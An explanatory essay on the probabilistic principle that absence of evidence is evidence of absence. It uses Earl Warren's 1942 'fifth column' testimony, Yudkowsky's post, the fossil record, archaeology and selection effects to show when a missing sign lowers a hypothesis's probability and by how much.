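# Absence of Evidence as Evidence of Absence

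## What did Earl Warren argue, and what did Yudkowsky say was wrong with it?

"Absence of evidence is evidence of absence" is a principle of probabilistic reasoning. If seeing a certain sign would make a claim more probable, then looking for that sign and not seeing it must make the claim less probable, though perhaps only slightly. The principle follows from the elementary rules of probability, and it contradicts the more familiar proverb "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, explained it in a short post, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on 12 August 2007. He built the post around an argument that Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, made to a congressional committee during the Second World War.

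### The testimony

On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, a House of Representatives committee held a hearing in San Francisco on enemy aliens and the removal of Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast. Two days earlier, President Roosevelt had signed the order allowing the removal. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, Warren called the order "most wise" and explained why he thought California needed it.

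Much of Warren's case concerned land. He had asked the state's district attorneys to map every property that Japanese people owned or occupied, and the maps showed farms beside airfields, aircraft factories, power lines and oil fields. In his written statement, he granted that many of these people were there by coincidence, but he did not believe that all of them were. He also argued that sabotage was as much a part of Axis warfare as any naval operation, so the enemy must have planned some for California. The people who would carry it out were a "fifth column", the term then used for a secret group inside a country that works for its enemy.

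Warren complained that many people took the absence of sabotage in California since the war began as a sign that the enemy had planned none. He called this absence "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him "more than perhaps any other factor" that the sabotage to come was timed, just as Pearl Harbor had been, and that Californians were "being lulled into a false sense of security".

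The committee's chairman, John Tolan, said military leaders had told the committee that an enemy could attack the coast, and that sabotage would presumably come at the same time. He suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves before then. "Exactly," Warren replied. He argued that sporadic sabotage over the previous two months would have put the public and the federal authorities so much on the alert that no real fifth-column operation could succeed when the attack came.

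Warren drew the same kind of inference from a lack of informants. About ten days before the hearing, he had asked a meeting of about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever brought them information about subversion or disloyalty. None had. Warren found this "almost unbelievable", since Germans and Italians came forward readily. He did not mention that a community with no subversives would have nothing to report. His own officers had not looked for plots either. He told the committee that they left that work to the FBI, on the President's instruction. The absence he found ominous was therefore a lack of visible damage and volunteered tips.

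Roosevelt had already issued the order when Warren testified, so the testimony did not cause it. But Warren had been among the officials calling for removal beforehand, according to William Rehnquist, who was Chief Justice when he wrote about the episode in American Heritage (1998). Between February and August 1942 the government moved about 112,000 people, about two-thirds of them American by birth, from their homes in California, Oregon and Washington to camps with barbed wire and armed guards. Both figures come from VQR's *The Unacknowledged Lesson* (1979), a literary quarterly essay by one of Warren's former law clerks. Many families had to sell their houses and businesses before they left. The Supreme Court upheld a curfew on Japanese Americans in 1943 and the removal itself in 1944, though it ruled at the same time that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was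 loyal. Most of those still in the camps went free by the beginning of 1945.

Warren took a long time to say he had changed his mind. In June 1943, by then governor, he told a conference of governors that if the detainees came back, nobody would be able to tell a saboteur from anyone else. A few weeks later a friend, the transit executive Alfred J. Lundberg, wrote to urge fair treatment for the loyal evacuees, in a letter that gives Wollenberg's *Dear Earl* its title. Warren was still publicly defending the Court's wartime decisions in 1962. In his memoirs, published in 1977, three years after his death, VQR quotes him as writing that he "deeply regretted the removal order and my own testimony advocating it", and that it had been wrong to act so impulsively "without positive evidence of disloyalty", the lack of which he had treated in 1942 as a reason for alarm.

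### How the quotation reached the post

Yudkowsky took the episode from *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, a 1988 book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, rather than from the transcript. The book version of *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* cites pages 250 to 251 of Dawes's book. Dawes offered the testimony as an example of fitting evidence to a hypothesis after the fact.

Dawes's account contains two mistakes, and the post repeats both. It calls Warren the governor of California, but in February 1942 Culbert Olson was governor and Warren was attorney general. It also has a questioner point out the lack of sabotage, with the "ominous sign" remark as Warren's answer. In the transcript, Warren raises the lack of sabotage himself, and Tolan's question about saboteurs tipping their hands comes afterwards. The first mistake is harmless. The second matters slightly, because Warren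 volunteered the lack of sabotage as his most persuasive evidence rather than explaining it away when challenged. If anything, that makes him a better example for Yudkowsky's purpose.

### Two hypotheses and a quiet winter

A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let H be the hypothesis that a Japanese American fifth column existed, and ¬H ("not H") its denial. (Yudkowsky calls these H1 and H2.) Let E be sabotage, the sign being looked for, and ¬E the result of looking for sabotage and finding none. Warren's *prior* is his credence in H before he considered the absence of sabotage, and his *posterior* is his credence afterwards. His prior was evidently high, since he was already warning in the spring of 1941, months before Pearl Harbor, that the totalitarian powers were attempting fifth-column work in the United States. *Evidence* is any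 observation that should raise or lower a person's credence in a claim, even slightly.

Yudkowsky asks how probable each hypothesis made what happened. An observation raises the credence of whichever hypothesis gave it the higher probability, at the expense of the other. Warren had a plausible explanation of why a fifth column would keep quiet, but he didn't compare how likely quiet was with and without one. Yudkowsky says that a fifth column might delay its sabotage, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no fifth column. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disciplined fifth column had a 90 percent chance of doing nothing all winter, and that a population without a fifth column had a 99 percent chance of producing no sabotage. The quiet would then be evidence against a fifth column, even though a fifth column would probably have kept quiet too.

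This reasoning contains two separate claims, and they stand on different ground. One is a theorem. Write P(H) for the prior, P(H | E) for the credence that H deserves once E is known, and P(H | ¬E) for the credence it deserves once ¬E is known. Then:

If P(H | E) > P(H), then P(H | ¬E) < P(H).

If finding sabotage would have made a fifth column more probable, finding none must make it less probable, because the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors and so must lie between them. This doesn't depend on any facts about Japan, California or 1942.

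The other claim is a factual premise about how saboteurs and ordinary people behave:

P(¬E | H) < P(¬E | ¬H).

An absence of sabotage is less likely with a fifth column than without one. No rule of probability guarantees this, but Yudkowsky supports it with the generalisation that, in the vast majority of real cases, a cause may fail to produce signs of itself, but those signs are even less likely without the cause. This is sensible, and it is close to obvious for a population with no wish to commit sabotage. It could still fail. Several early commenters defended Warren by supposing that disaffected individuals would have acted alone unless an organisation was holding them back, in which case the absence of sabotage might be evidence that the organisation existed. Warren's words also allow a narrower reading, in which he assumed that the fifth column existed and inferred only that it was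 waiting to act.

Yudkowsky seems to have noticed that his first wording blurred the two claims. The 2007 text stated that the chance of no sabotage from a fifth column "cannot be as large" as the chance of none without one, which sounds like mathematics. The current text has "won't be as large", which sounds like a judgement about the world, and is one. (The early version also defined E as sabotage and then, a line later, used it for the lack of sabotage. The symbol ¬E in the current text repairs that.)

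Someone who rejects the premise can still accept the theorem. But as Yudkowsky explains in his next post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, anyone who counts "no sabotage" as evidence for a fifth column must also count sabotage as evidence against one. One commenter on the original post thought Warren would obviously not have accepted this, and that officials would have used any real act of sabotage as a further reason to lock people up. The transcript does not show whether the commenter was right about Warren. Warren said that early sabotage would have spoiled the enemy's plan by alerting everybody, but he did not say that it would have made him doubt there was a plan, and nobody on the committee asked him what would have made him doubt it.

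The next post opens with an older example of the same fault. In 1631, Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their judges reasoned. They took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good one, since witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Spee could see the fault because he sat through many cases, whereas someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one argument from each pair. The record of Warren's reasoning is limited in the same way, because it shows how he interpreted the absence of sabotage but not how he would have interpreted sabotage, since none had occurred.

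*Conservation of Expected Evidence* also gives the general law behind the theorem, that the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior. Yudkowsky calls the rule about absence a special case of this law, although readers of the blog met the rule first.

### The proverb with "not" in it

Yudkowsky's title inverts a saying that was already more than a century old. Stephen Goranson, who researches early uses of phrases, found it in *The Glacialists' Magazine* for December 1895. That was the earliest exact match he had found when he posted *completing "absence of evidence..."* (2014) to a linguists' mailing list. Close variants go back to 1887, as Brewer notes in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, a philosopher's study of how geologists use the idea.

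The 1895 quarrel was about boulders in parts of England that do not match the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them there, but Henry Howorth disagreed and proposed that Danish pirates had brought some of them over as anchors. He demanded to know where the glacier had left its terminal moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier piles up at its front edge. Thomas Sheppard answered that geologists had already identified a possible moraine, and that even the lack of one would not mean there had been no ice sheet. He cited the geologist Dugald Bell's remark that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

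A hundred years later Carl Sagan and Ann Druyan made the phrase famous by including it in a list of logical and rhetorical fallacies. They were criticising the appeal to ignorance, which treats a claim as true because nobody has disproved it, or as false because nobody has proved it. The proverb is sound advice against that habit. Palaeontologists long believed that the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period because it was missing from the later fossil record, but a live one was found off South Africa in 1938.

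The coelacanth is consistent with Yudkowsky's post, which separates evidence from proof. He writes that absence of proof is not proof of absence. In logic, "if A then B" does not imply "if not A then not B", so although sabotage by an organised ring would prove that a ring existed, a lack of sabotage would not prove that there was none. Evidence changes a credence without settling the question, and the change may be tiny. Fossils form so rarely that one missing fossil is very weak evidence against a species' existence. The proverb is correct as a remark about proof, but as a remark about evidence in the sense defined above, it is false whenever the sign would have counted in favour of the hypothesis.

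Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science whom Brewer discusses, offers a plausible explanation for why careful people keep saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. When a search was unlikely to find anything even if the claim were true, finding nothing makes only a small difference to how probable the claim is, and "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". Everyday usage encourages this, because outside probability theory people seldom call something evidence unless it is strong enough to be worth mentioning.

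Bell did not always follow his own maxim. In an 1897 paper, he attacked the theory that the boulders had drifted into place on floating ice while the land lay under the sea. His main argument was that the traces of such a sea were missing. He reasoned that water that high would have left marks in "innumerable localities all over the country". His opponents could point to only a few, so thinly scattered that he attributed them to some other cause.

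## Why must a missing sign lower the probability, and by how much?

If a hypothesis H is true, a search for the sign E will either find it or not. The probability of H is therefore the probability that H is true and the sign turns up, plus the probability that H is true and it doesn't:

P(H) = P(H | E)P(E) + P(H | ¬E)P(¬E).

The two weights, P(E) and P(¬E), add up to 1, so the prior is a weighted average of the two posteriors. Suppose that finding the sign would raise the credence, so that P(H | E) is above P(H). If P(H | ¬E) were at or above the prior, the average would exceed the prior, which is impossible because they are equal. So P(H | ¬E) must be below the prior.

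A missing sign E lowers the probability of a hypothesis H only if two conditions hold. One is that neither the sign's presence nor its absence is certain beforehand. If the sign was certain to appear, seeing it doesn't change the probability of H, and P(H | ¬E) is undefined.

The other is that E either happens or doesn't, with ¬E covering every other outcome. This matters when a search returns something more specific than "nothing". Elliott Sober's main example is a search for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species, which would favour the hypothesis that they share an ancestor. An expedition that fails to find one may still find other fossils, and Sober points out that those could count for or against common ancestry. The theorem guarantees only that failing to find an intermediate, taken by itself, counts against it.

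A missing sign also counts as evidence only if the search took place. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, Strevens (2008) sets aside an expedition that has not yet returned and one whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. Nobody thinks either is evidence about ancestry. For a completed search, Strevens calls the theorem the "risk principle", which says that an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it.

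### The size of the fall

Multiplying the prior by P(E) + P(¬E), which equals 1, and collecting terms turns the first equation into a balance:

P(¬E)[P(H) − P(H | ¬E)] = P(E)[P(H | E) − P(H)].

The fall in credence if the sign is missing, multiplied by the probability that it is missing, equals the rise in credence if the sign appears, multiplied by the probability that it appears. So when a sign is very unlikely to appear, its absence can lower credence only slightly, even though its appearance could raise credence a lot.

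To work out the fall in a particular case, two numbers are needed besides the prior. The *detection rate*, P(E | H), is the chance of seeing the sign if the hypothesis is true. The *false-alarm rate*, P(E | ¬H), is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a missing sign it is

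(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by this ratio. (Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.)

Suppose a thorough search has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and the hypothesis has a prior probability of 20 percent. In 1,000 such cases, the hypothesis is true in 200, and the search misses the sign in 20 of those. The hypothesis is false in the other 800, and the search correctly finds nothing in 760 of those. The hypothesis is therefore true in only 20 of the 780 cases where the search finds nothing, so finding nothing lowers its probability from 20 percent to about 2.6 percent.

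A cursory search might have a detection rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It would find no sign in 180 of the 200 true cases and 792 of the 800 false ones, so a missing sign would lower the credence only to about 18.5 percent. Finding the sign would raise it to about 71 percent, since 20 of the 28 cases with a sign are true. By the balance equation, the fall is much smaller than the rise because it is much more likely. A 97.2 percent chance of a 1.5-point fall balances a 2.8 percent chance of a 51-point rise.

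Finding nothing in the cursory search is weak evidence mainly because the search has a low detection rate. Even if false alarms never happened, so that finding the sign would prove the hypothesis, not finding it would still multiply the odds by 0.9. Whatever the false-alarm rate, this multiplier cannot fall below 1 minus the detection rate. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, where he says that the absence of a "weakly permitted" observation is very weak evidence even if the alternative hypothesis does not allow that observation at all.

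Small falls in probability can add up. Twenty cursory searches that all find nothing multiply the odds by 0.909 twenty times, which lowers the credence from 20 percent to about 3.6 percent. This holds only if the searches are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the hypothesis was true, the result of one search would not help us predict the result of another.

Searches often fail for a shared reason. Suppose that in half of the cases where the hypothesis is true, something has destroyed every trace, and that in the other half each search has a 20 percent chance of success. A single search still has a detection rate of 10 percent. But twenty failures now leave the credence at about 13 percent, because they nearly rule out the cases where traces survived and do very little to rule out the cases where none did. A twenty-first search of the same kind would add almost no evidence.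 Searching somewhere the traces could not have been destroyed in the same way would be better.

### The proverb as a limit

In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, the discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, used the same ratio to explain what is right about the old proverb. The contributor compared waiting half an hour for a bus that should come every ten minutes with questioning a suspect who does not confess. Seeing a bus would be strong evidence that the line is running, just as a confession would be strong evidence of guilt. The missing bus is also strong evidence that there is no service today, but the missing confession is only weak evidence of innocence, since guilty people often don't confess.

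If p is the detection rate and r is the strength of a positive finding (the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate), the likelihood ratio for a missing sign is (1 − p)/(1 − p/r). When r is fixed and p shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches 1, which would leave the probability unchanged. For example, with r at 10 and a prior of 20 percent, finding the sign always raises the probability to 71 percent. Not finding it lowers the probability to 18.5 percent when p is one in ten, 19.9 percent when p is one in a hundred, and 19.99 percent when p is one in a thousand. So when r is greater than 1, a missing sign is always some evidence of absence, but it can be so weak that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is nearly true.

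However, this is approximately true only when each search is considered alone. If a thousand independent searches, each with a detection rate of one in a thousand, all found nothing, the credence would fall to about 9 percent. Someone who rounded the effect of each search to zero would still have a credence of 20 percent.

Sober's 2009 treatment of fossils shows why palaeontology is so close to this limit. If evolution is gradual and two species have a common ancestor, intermediate forms must have existed. If the species have separate ancestors, intermediates may still have existed, with probability q. Let a be the chance that an expedition finds a fossil of an intermediate that did exist, and assume, as Sober does for simplicity, that a is the same under both hypotheses. The detection rate is then a and the false-alarm rate is a times q, so a find has a likelihood ratio of 1/q, whatever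 the value of a. The ratio for a missing fossil is (1 − a)/(1 − aq), which does depend on a and is close to 1 because fossils are so rare that a is tiny.

Strevens draws a different lesson from this asymmetry. Scientists can agree on what a fossil find shows without agreeing on how likely the find was. To say how much a failure shows, they would need a value for a, which depends on where the creature lived, what ate it, how its remains might have been preserved and whether they ended up where the expedition dug. Experts will guess differently, so they will all agree that the failure counts against the intermediate, but not on how much. They then cannot tell whether to conclude that it never existed or that they have "not looked nearly hard enough". Strevens therefore reads the proverb as saying that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence.

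This fairly describes many scientific disputes, but the disagreement does not always matter. If every expert puts a below 0.1, they all agree that the ratio lies between 0.9 and 1, and nobody's credence should move far. The disagreement matters when some of them think the search was good. With q at 0.1, an expert who puts a at 0.5 should roughly halve the odds, while one who puts it at 0.95 should divide them by about 18.

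### Gaps in the fossil record and the silent sky

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* applies the rule to the complaint that gaps in the fossil record undermine evolution. Yudkowsky calls this complaint a fallacy. He points to the rarity of fossils, which keeps the likelihood ratio near 1, and to the "many strong positive observations" already on record, which make the prior odds very high. If those observations had put the odds of common ancestry at 10,000 to 1, a failed expedition with the same rates as the cursory search would lower them to about 9,100 to 1. The gap is evidence against common ancestry, but it makes no practical difference.

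The other example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we have seen no sign of other civilisations even though the galaxy seems to have had ample room and time for them. Yudkowsky says that here there are "no positive observations at all", and so "it is time to worry". Unlike in the first example, no earlier discovery outweighs the silence, but the strength of that silence as evidence still depends on the detection rate. Carl Sagan used the proverb in this debate with some justification, since astronomers have examined so little of the sky.

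How much a missing sign lowers the probability depends heavily on which hypothesis is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that each civilisation in the galaxy independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing something we would have noticed by now. If there are ten civilisations, the chance of total silence is 99 percent, so silence is almost no evidence against their existence. If there are 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so silence is overwhelming evidence against a galaxy that crowded, unless the civilisations share some reason for being hard to see. In that case their silences are not independent, just as repeated searches are not independent when they all look where every trace has been destroyed.

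### When missing evidence is strong

At the other end of the scale, a missing sign can be as strong as any positive finding, because the likelihood ratio approaches zero as the detection rate approaches 100 percent. In *Absence of Evidence*, Allen Downey, who writes statistics textbooks, estimates a 99 percent chance that people would have found unicorns by now if there were any, because they have explored most of the world's land. Finding none is then 100 times as probable if unicorns don't exist as if they do.

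Downey's more realistic example comes from The Economist, which looked across countries for a link between the spread of smartphones or social media and rates of suicide and self-harm among young people, and found none. He counts this as evidence, possibly weak, against the claim that social media is a major cause of the rise in self-harm among teenage girls. The Economist's conclusion was about social media as the "sole or main cause". That wording is wise because a main cause would probably show up in national figures, while a minor one might easily not.

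Efraim Wallach argued in 2019 that archaeology is unusual among the sciences of the past because its detection rates are often high. People leave many objects behind, and stone, pottery and metal last. One estimate for the Stone Age is 10 to 100 stone tools per person per year, and a survey in the central Sahara found an average of 75 artefacts per square metre. Wallach adapts Sober's model, where a is the chance that archaeologists find a trace that is there, and q is the chance that a stray object from the period ended up on a site where nobody lived at the time. For a proper excavation he suggests 80 percent for a and 10 percent for q, which makes finding nothing nearly five times as probable if the site was uninhabited as if it was inhabited. For a single walk across the surface, with a at 20 percent, finding nothing is only about 1.2 times as probable.

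In the early 1930s, the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause excavated et-Tell, the mound that scholars generally identified as the biblical city of Ai. She found remains from before and after the Middle and Late Bronze Ages but almost none from those periods, and many scholars concluded that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened. The earlier and later remains are important to the argument because they show that objects survived at et-Tell and that her methods could find them. Archaeologists discounted the few sherds from the missing periods as strays, which is reasonable because a town would have left thousands.

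Wallach notes that this reasoning has limits. Nomads leave little behind, cloth and papyrus rot, and archaeologists can seldom tell from pots what language their owners spoke. An excavation is also good evidence only about the place excavated. For years archaeologists found no trace of people in the Americas from before about 13,500 years ago and inferred that nobody had lived there earlier. Discoveries at other sites later seriously challenged that inference.

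### Brewer's objection

Sober and Wallach argue that missing evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis when we had good reason to expect that evidence, and only weakly otherwise. Matthew Brewer, the philosopher who traced the proverb back to the quarrel over glaciers, thinks this account leaves out something geologists rightly do.

His case is when plate tectonics began. Estimates range from about four billion years ago to less than one billion. Some rocks, including blueschist and rocks altered at extremely high pressure, seem to form only when one plate slides beneath another. Ophiolites, which are pieces of ocean floor pushed up onto land, also point to moving plates. These three kinds of evidence appear in the geological record only within about the last billion years, so the geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics started then. Others reply that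 older blueschist eroded away, that a hotter Earth recycled its crust too fast to preserve it, or that blueschist did not form under the conditions of the time.

Brewer doubts that anyone can strongly expect to find traces of events so long ago, so on the probabilistic account the absence of traces should be very weak evidence. He thinks geologists should treat it as evidence anyway, because this gives them a framework for investigating the assumptions behind the inference. Stern then has to show that the rocks would have survived, and his opponents have to explain what happened to them.

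None of this contradicts the theorem. Brewer accepts that the proverb is technically false and that missing evidence is weak evidence if we didn't expect to find it. He adds a good reason for working on a hypothesis, since a weak clue can be well worth following up if the work might settle the matter. But that is not a reason for a higher credence. Brewer blurs this distinction a little when he says that geologists should act as if the hypothesis were true, and likens that to the Bayesian idea of credence as a willingness to bet. A geologist can spend ten years on an idea she thinks has a 5 percent chance of being right, and still refuse to bet on it at even odds.

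His example probably also fits the probabilistic account. Stern argues that erosion affects the three kinds of rock differently, so if it had destroyed the older ones, their abundances would not rise and fall together through time as they do. He also points out that other traces of plate tectonics survive from nearly two billion years ago, so it is hard to blame decay for a gap in more recent rocks. Both arguments support a high detection rate. An article in Elements, a magazine for mineralogists and geochemists, similarly suggests that disputes over the timing of plate tectonics are mostly about missing evidence that "should be present and observable". Stern may be wrong about the detection rate, since some process peculiar to the period could have removed all three kinds of rock. Finding such a process would make the missing blueschist much weaker evidence, and ruling one out would make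 it stronger, even if nobody examined another rock.

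## When does finding nothing tell us nothing, or even support the claim?

Finding nothing leaves the credence unchanged when the search is equally likely to turn up the sign whether the hypothesis is true or false, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. The simplest case is that nobody looked, since the detection rate and false-alarm rate of a search that never took place are both zero.

### Searches that could not have succeeded

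In May 2021 Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger who wrote a weekly review of the Covid pandemic, proposed a "Law of No Evidence", which holds that any claim that there is "no evidence" of something is "evidence of bullshit". *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, which another writer posted a day later, argues that the law and Yudkowsky's title are both correct, because "no evidence" has two meanings. "There is no evidence of Bigfoot" counts against Bigfoot if it means that explorers looked for the creature and didn't find it, but not if it means that nobody looked.

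Mowshowitz's law is itself an inference from missing evidence. An official who knew of a large trial in which a treatment had failed would normally cite it. If the official says only that there is "no evidence" the treatment works, the missing citation suggests that there was no such trial. The law is too sweeping as he states it, since people with good negative results sometimes say "no evidence" too, but it is a good reason to ask who looked and how.

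Finding nothing is no evidence of absence if the search could not have detected the thing. One commenter on *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* pointed out that nobody can see the planets of other stars with the naked eye, so seeing none in the night sky gave him no evidence about whether they exist. One reply called it extremely weak evidence, and another put its strength at zero. Zero is right if the eye cannot detect such a planet at all, because any reported sighting would then be a mistake, and people would make that mistake just as often if those planets did not exist. The theorem still holds, because it applies only where seeing the sign would raise the credence, and a naked-eye report of a distant planet should not.

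The same commenter also claimed that the only way to know that a search can find something is to find something. If so, no failed search could count against anything until a similar one had succeeded, and people could never learn that a thing did not exist. Another reader gave the example of someone who hears that they have a million dollars, checks their pockets and all their accounts, and doesn't find it. They can safely conclude that they don't have the money, because they already know that bank statements show money when it is there. Searchers can often measure a detection rate on other targets in this way. At et-Tell, Marquet-Krause's finds from earlier and later periods provided such a measure.

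When someone had a motive to look for evidence and has none to show, the case falls between a failed search and no search. A commenter described how Vibram, which makes shoes with separate toes, had settled a lawsuit because it could not justify its claims about health benefits. He argued that if nobody had run a good experiment, the lack of proof fitted "the shoes work" just as well as "the shoes don't work". Another reader replied that anybody would grow more sceptical if the company failed to defend its claims in court again and again for a thousand years, so a single failure must count for something. This seems right, because Vibram would have profited from a favourable study and was more likely to have one if the shoes worked. How much the failure counts depends on how likely the company was to pay for a proper trial, which nobody in the discussion tried to estimate.

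### What the net could not catch

Sometimes a search produces plenty of observations, but only of one kind. Sober uses an example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which someone nets fish from a lake and all of them are long. One hypothesis is that all the fish in the lake are long, and another is that only half are. If the net holds fish of every size, ten long fish in a row are about a thousand times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second. But if the holes let short fish escape, every fish caught will be long either way, so the absence of short fish is no evidence for either hypothesis. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because the method of observing limits what the observer could have seen.

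Sober adds that his argument assumes the net will fill with fish whichever hypothesis is true. If the crew dragged the net for exactly an hour, a lake with only long fish might yield twice as many as a lake where half the fish could slip through. The number of fish caught would then be evidence about which hypothesis is true, although their length still would not be.

A harder case is the firing squad, which the philosopher John Leslie made famous. A dozen marksmen fire at a prisoner from close range and all miss. The prisoner concludes that they probably meant to miss. In 2004 Sober objected that the prisoner could not have observed his own death. If he was able to observe the outcome at all, he was bound to find that he had survived, whatever the marksmen intended. On this view, his survival gives a bystander, who could have seen either outcome, evidence that the marksmen meant to miss,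 but it gives the prisoner none.

Most people find that hard to believe, and the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued in *Firing Squads and Fine-Tuning* (2005) that it rests on a mistake about what the prisoner should treat as background knowledge. The prisoner could not have observed his death, but he was not certain to observe his survival, because he might have observed nothing. Before the shots, he could have worked out how likely he was to be alive a minute later. If each marksman misses by accident one time in ten, independently of the others, all twelve miss about once in a trillion volleys. If they meant to miss, his survival was nearly certain. He should therefore draw the same conclusion as the bystander.

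The reply works partly because Sober assumes that his net would fill either way, which makes the catch uninformative. The prisoner, however, would almost certainly not have lived to observe anything if the marksmen had been trying to kill him. The larger dispute is about the argument that the physical constants are evidence of a designer because they permit life. Sober thinks a selection effect defeats that argument, and Weisberg thinks it doesn't. The firing squad analogy is less secure here, since the prisoner existed before the shots and could have formed an expectation about them, whereas nobody existed before the constants took their values.

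### A suspect who may be hiding

Warren argued that the enemy had chosen to hold off on sabotage. Poor observation doesn't explain the lack of evidence, because people would have noticed an explosion at a Californian aircraft factory, whatever else his officers might have missed.

The columnist Walter Lippmann had made the same argument as Warren on 12 February 1942, nine days before the hearing. He wrote that there had been no important sabotage on the Pacific coast since the war began. In the text that Digital History reprints, he called this "a sign that the blow is well-organized" and said that the enemy was saving it for maximum effect. Lippmann had recently met Warren and General John DeWitt, the army commander in the West, according to Densho Encyclopedia's *The Fifth Column on the Coast*. Leaders of the War and Justice Departments read the column during the final discussions about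 removal. Warren's testimony came too late to affect Roosevelt's order, but the same argument in Lippmann's column may have influenced it.

The commenters on *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* who defended Warren made a better case than he or Lippmann did. They split "no fifth column" into two possibilities: nobody wants to commit sabotage, or some people do but act alone. People acting alone would probably have done some minor damage by February, so the lack of sabotage that winter is evidence for a disciplined organisation over lone saboteurs.

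The table shows how this works with invented numbers. They are not estimates of anything in 1942.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of a quiet winter | Credence after quiet | Credence after sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs | 50% | 100% | 68% | 0% |
| Uncoordinated saboteurs | 30% | 20% | 8% | 92% |
| A disciplined group that waits | 20% | 90% | 24% | 8% |

The overall chance of quiet is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 74 percent. Each hypothesis's credence after quiet is its prior times its own chance of quiet, divided by 0.74. The credence for the waiting group rises from 20 to 24 percent, so the defenders have a point. But the total for saboteurs of any kind falls from 50 percent to about 32. The waiting group also goes from 40 percent as probable as innocence before the winter to 36 percent afterwards, because innocent people were even more likely to be quiet.

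These numbers also show that Yudkowsky's factual premise can fail. If H means an organised fifth column, then ¬H includes the loners. Quiet has a 90 percent chance under H but only a 70 percent chance under ¬H, so it raises the credence in H. The theorem still holds, because sabotage would lower that credence in this example. If the chance of quiet in each scenario stays the same, the quiet winter supports an organised group only if the chance of uncoordinated saboteurs, given no such group, was more than one in eight.

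Even then the effect is limited. Quiet can multiply the credence in an organised group by at most 1 divided by the overall chance of quiet, or about 1.35 in the example. One commenter gave the three hypotheses a third each and supposed that a disciplined group was practically certain to wait and that loners were practically certain to act. Even with these generous assumptions, quiet raises the credence in the group only from 33 to 50 percent. The lack of sabotage could be the most convincing factor of all, as Warren said it was, only if he found it very surprising.

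Another commenter gave the example of a ten-year-old who resists bedtime every night and then one evening goes up enthusiastically. His parents may well suspect a new scheme, though they should also think it more likely than before that he has changed his mind, since both explanations fit his behavior better than the idea that he is carrying on as usual. But the boy has a long record of wanting to stay up, and the commenter conceded that Japanese Americans had no comparable record of wartime sabotage, so their keeping the peace needed no special explanation. At least one incident counts against this. After Pearl Harbor, two Japanese Americans on the remote Hawaiian island of Niihau helped a downed Japanese pilot escape from the people holding him. That is some evidence that a few people might act alone, but it doesn't come close to showing that a winter without sabotage in California was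 strange.

### The price of the defence

By the theorem, anyone who uses this defence must treat petty sabotage as evidence against an organised plot. In the table, observing petty sabotage would lower the credence in the disciplined group from 20 percent to 8 percent, even though it would prove that saboteurs of some kind existed.

A defender can accept this without absurdity. One commenter argued that Warren would have found amateurish sabotage the least ominous, no sabotage more ominous, and expert sabotage the most ominous. This ordering makes sense if a competent enemy is far more dangerous than an incompetent one. If a coordinated strike would do a hundred times as much damage as the loners would, the quiet winter in the table raises the expected damage by about a fifth, even though it makes it less likely that there are any saboteurs.

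A commenter's example about the Mafia uses the same reasoning. A lot of crime in a district can suggest that the Mafia is strong there, but so can very little crime, since gangs keep order in their own neighbourhoods and sometimes corrupt the police. Both inferences can hold because, as another reader pointed out, high and low are not the only possibilities. An ordinary amount of crime has to count against a strong Mafia. Warren's defenders likewise need some outcome that would have counted against an organised fifth column, and the obvious candidate is a few small, clumsy attacks.

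The commenter who worked out one of the more careful defences thought it very unlikely that Warren would have treated such attacks that way. He wished that someone at the hearing had asked Warren exactly what he would accept as evidence that the fifth column did not exist. That question is awkward for the three-hypothesis defence, because small attacks would have counted against the existence of an organisation but would hardly have persuaded the committee to leave Japanese Americans alone.

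A better answer would have appealed to the passage of time. Another commenter asked whether the quiet would stop being ominous after six months, five years or two hundred years. A group waiting for the right moment must have some chance of acting each month. If that chance were 20 percent, the group would have only about a 7 percent chance of staying quiet for a year, so a quiet year would make the odds of such a group, relative to innocence, about 15 times lower. Warren gave no date. Once the government had removed Japanese Americans from the coast, further quiet there was little evidence of what they would have done.

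### A strong prior or a misreading?

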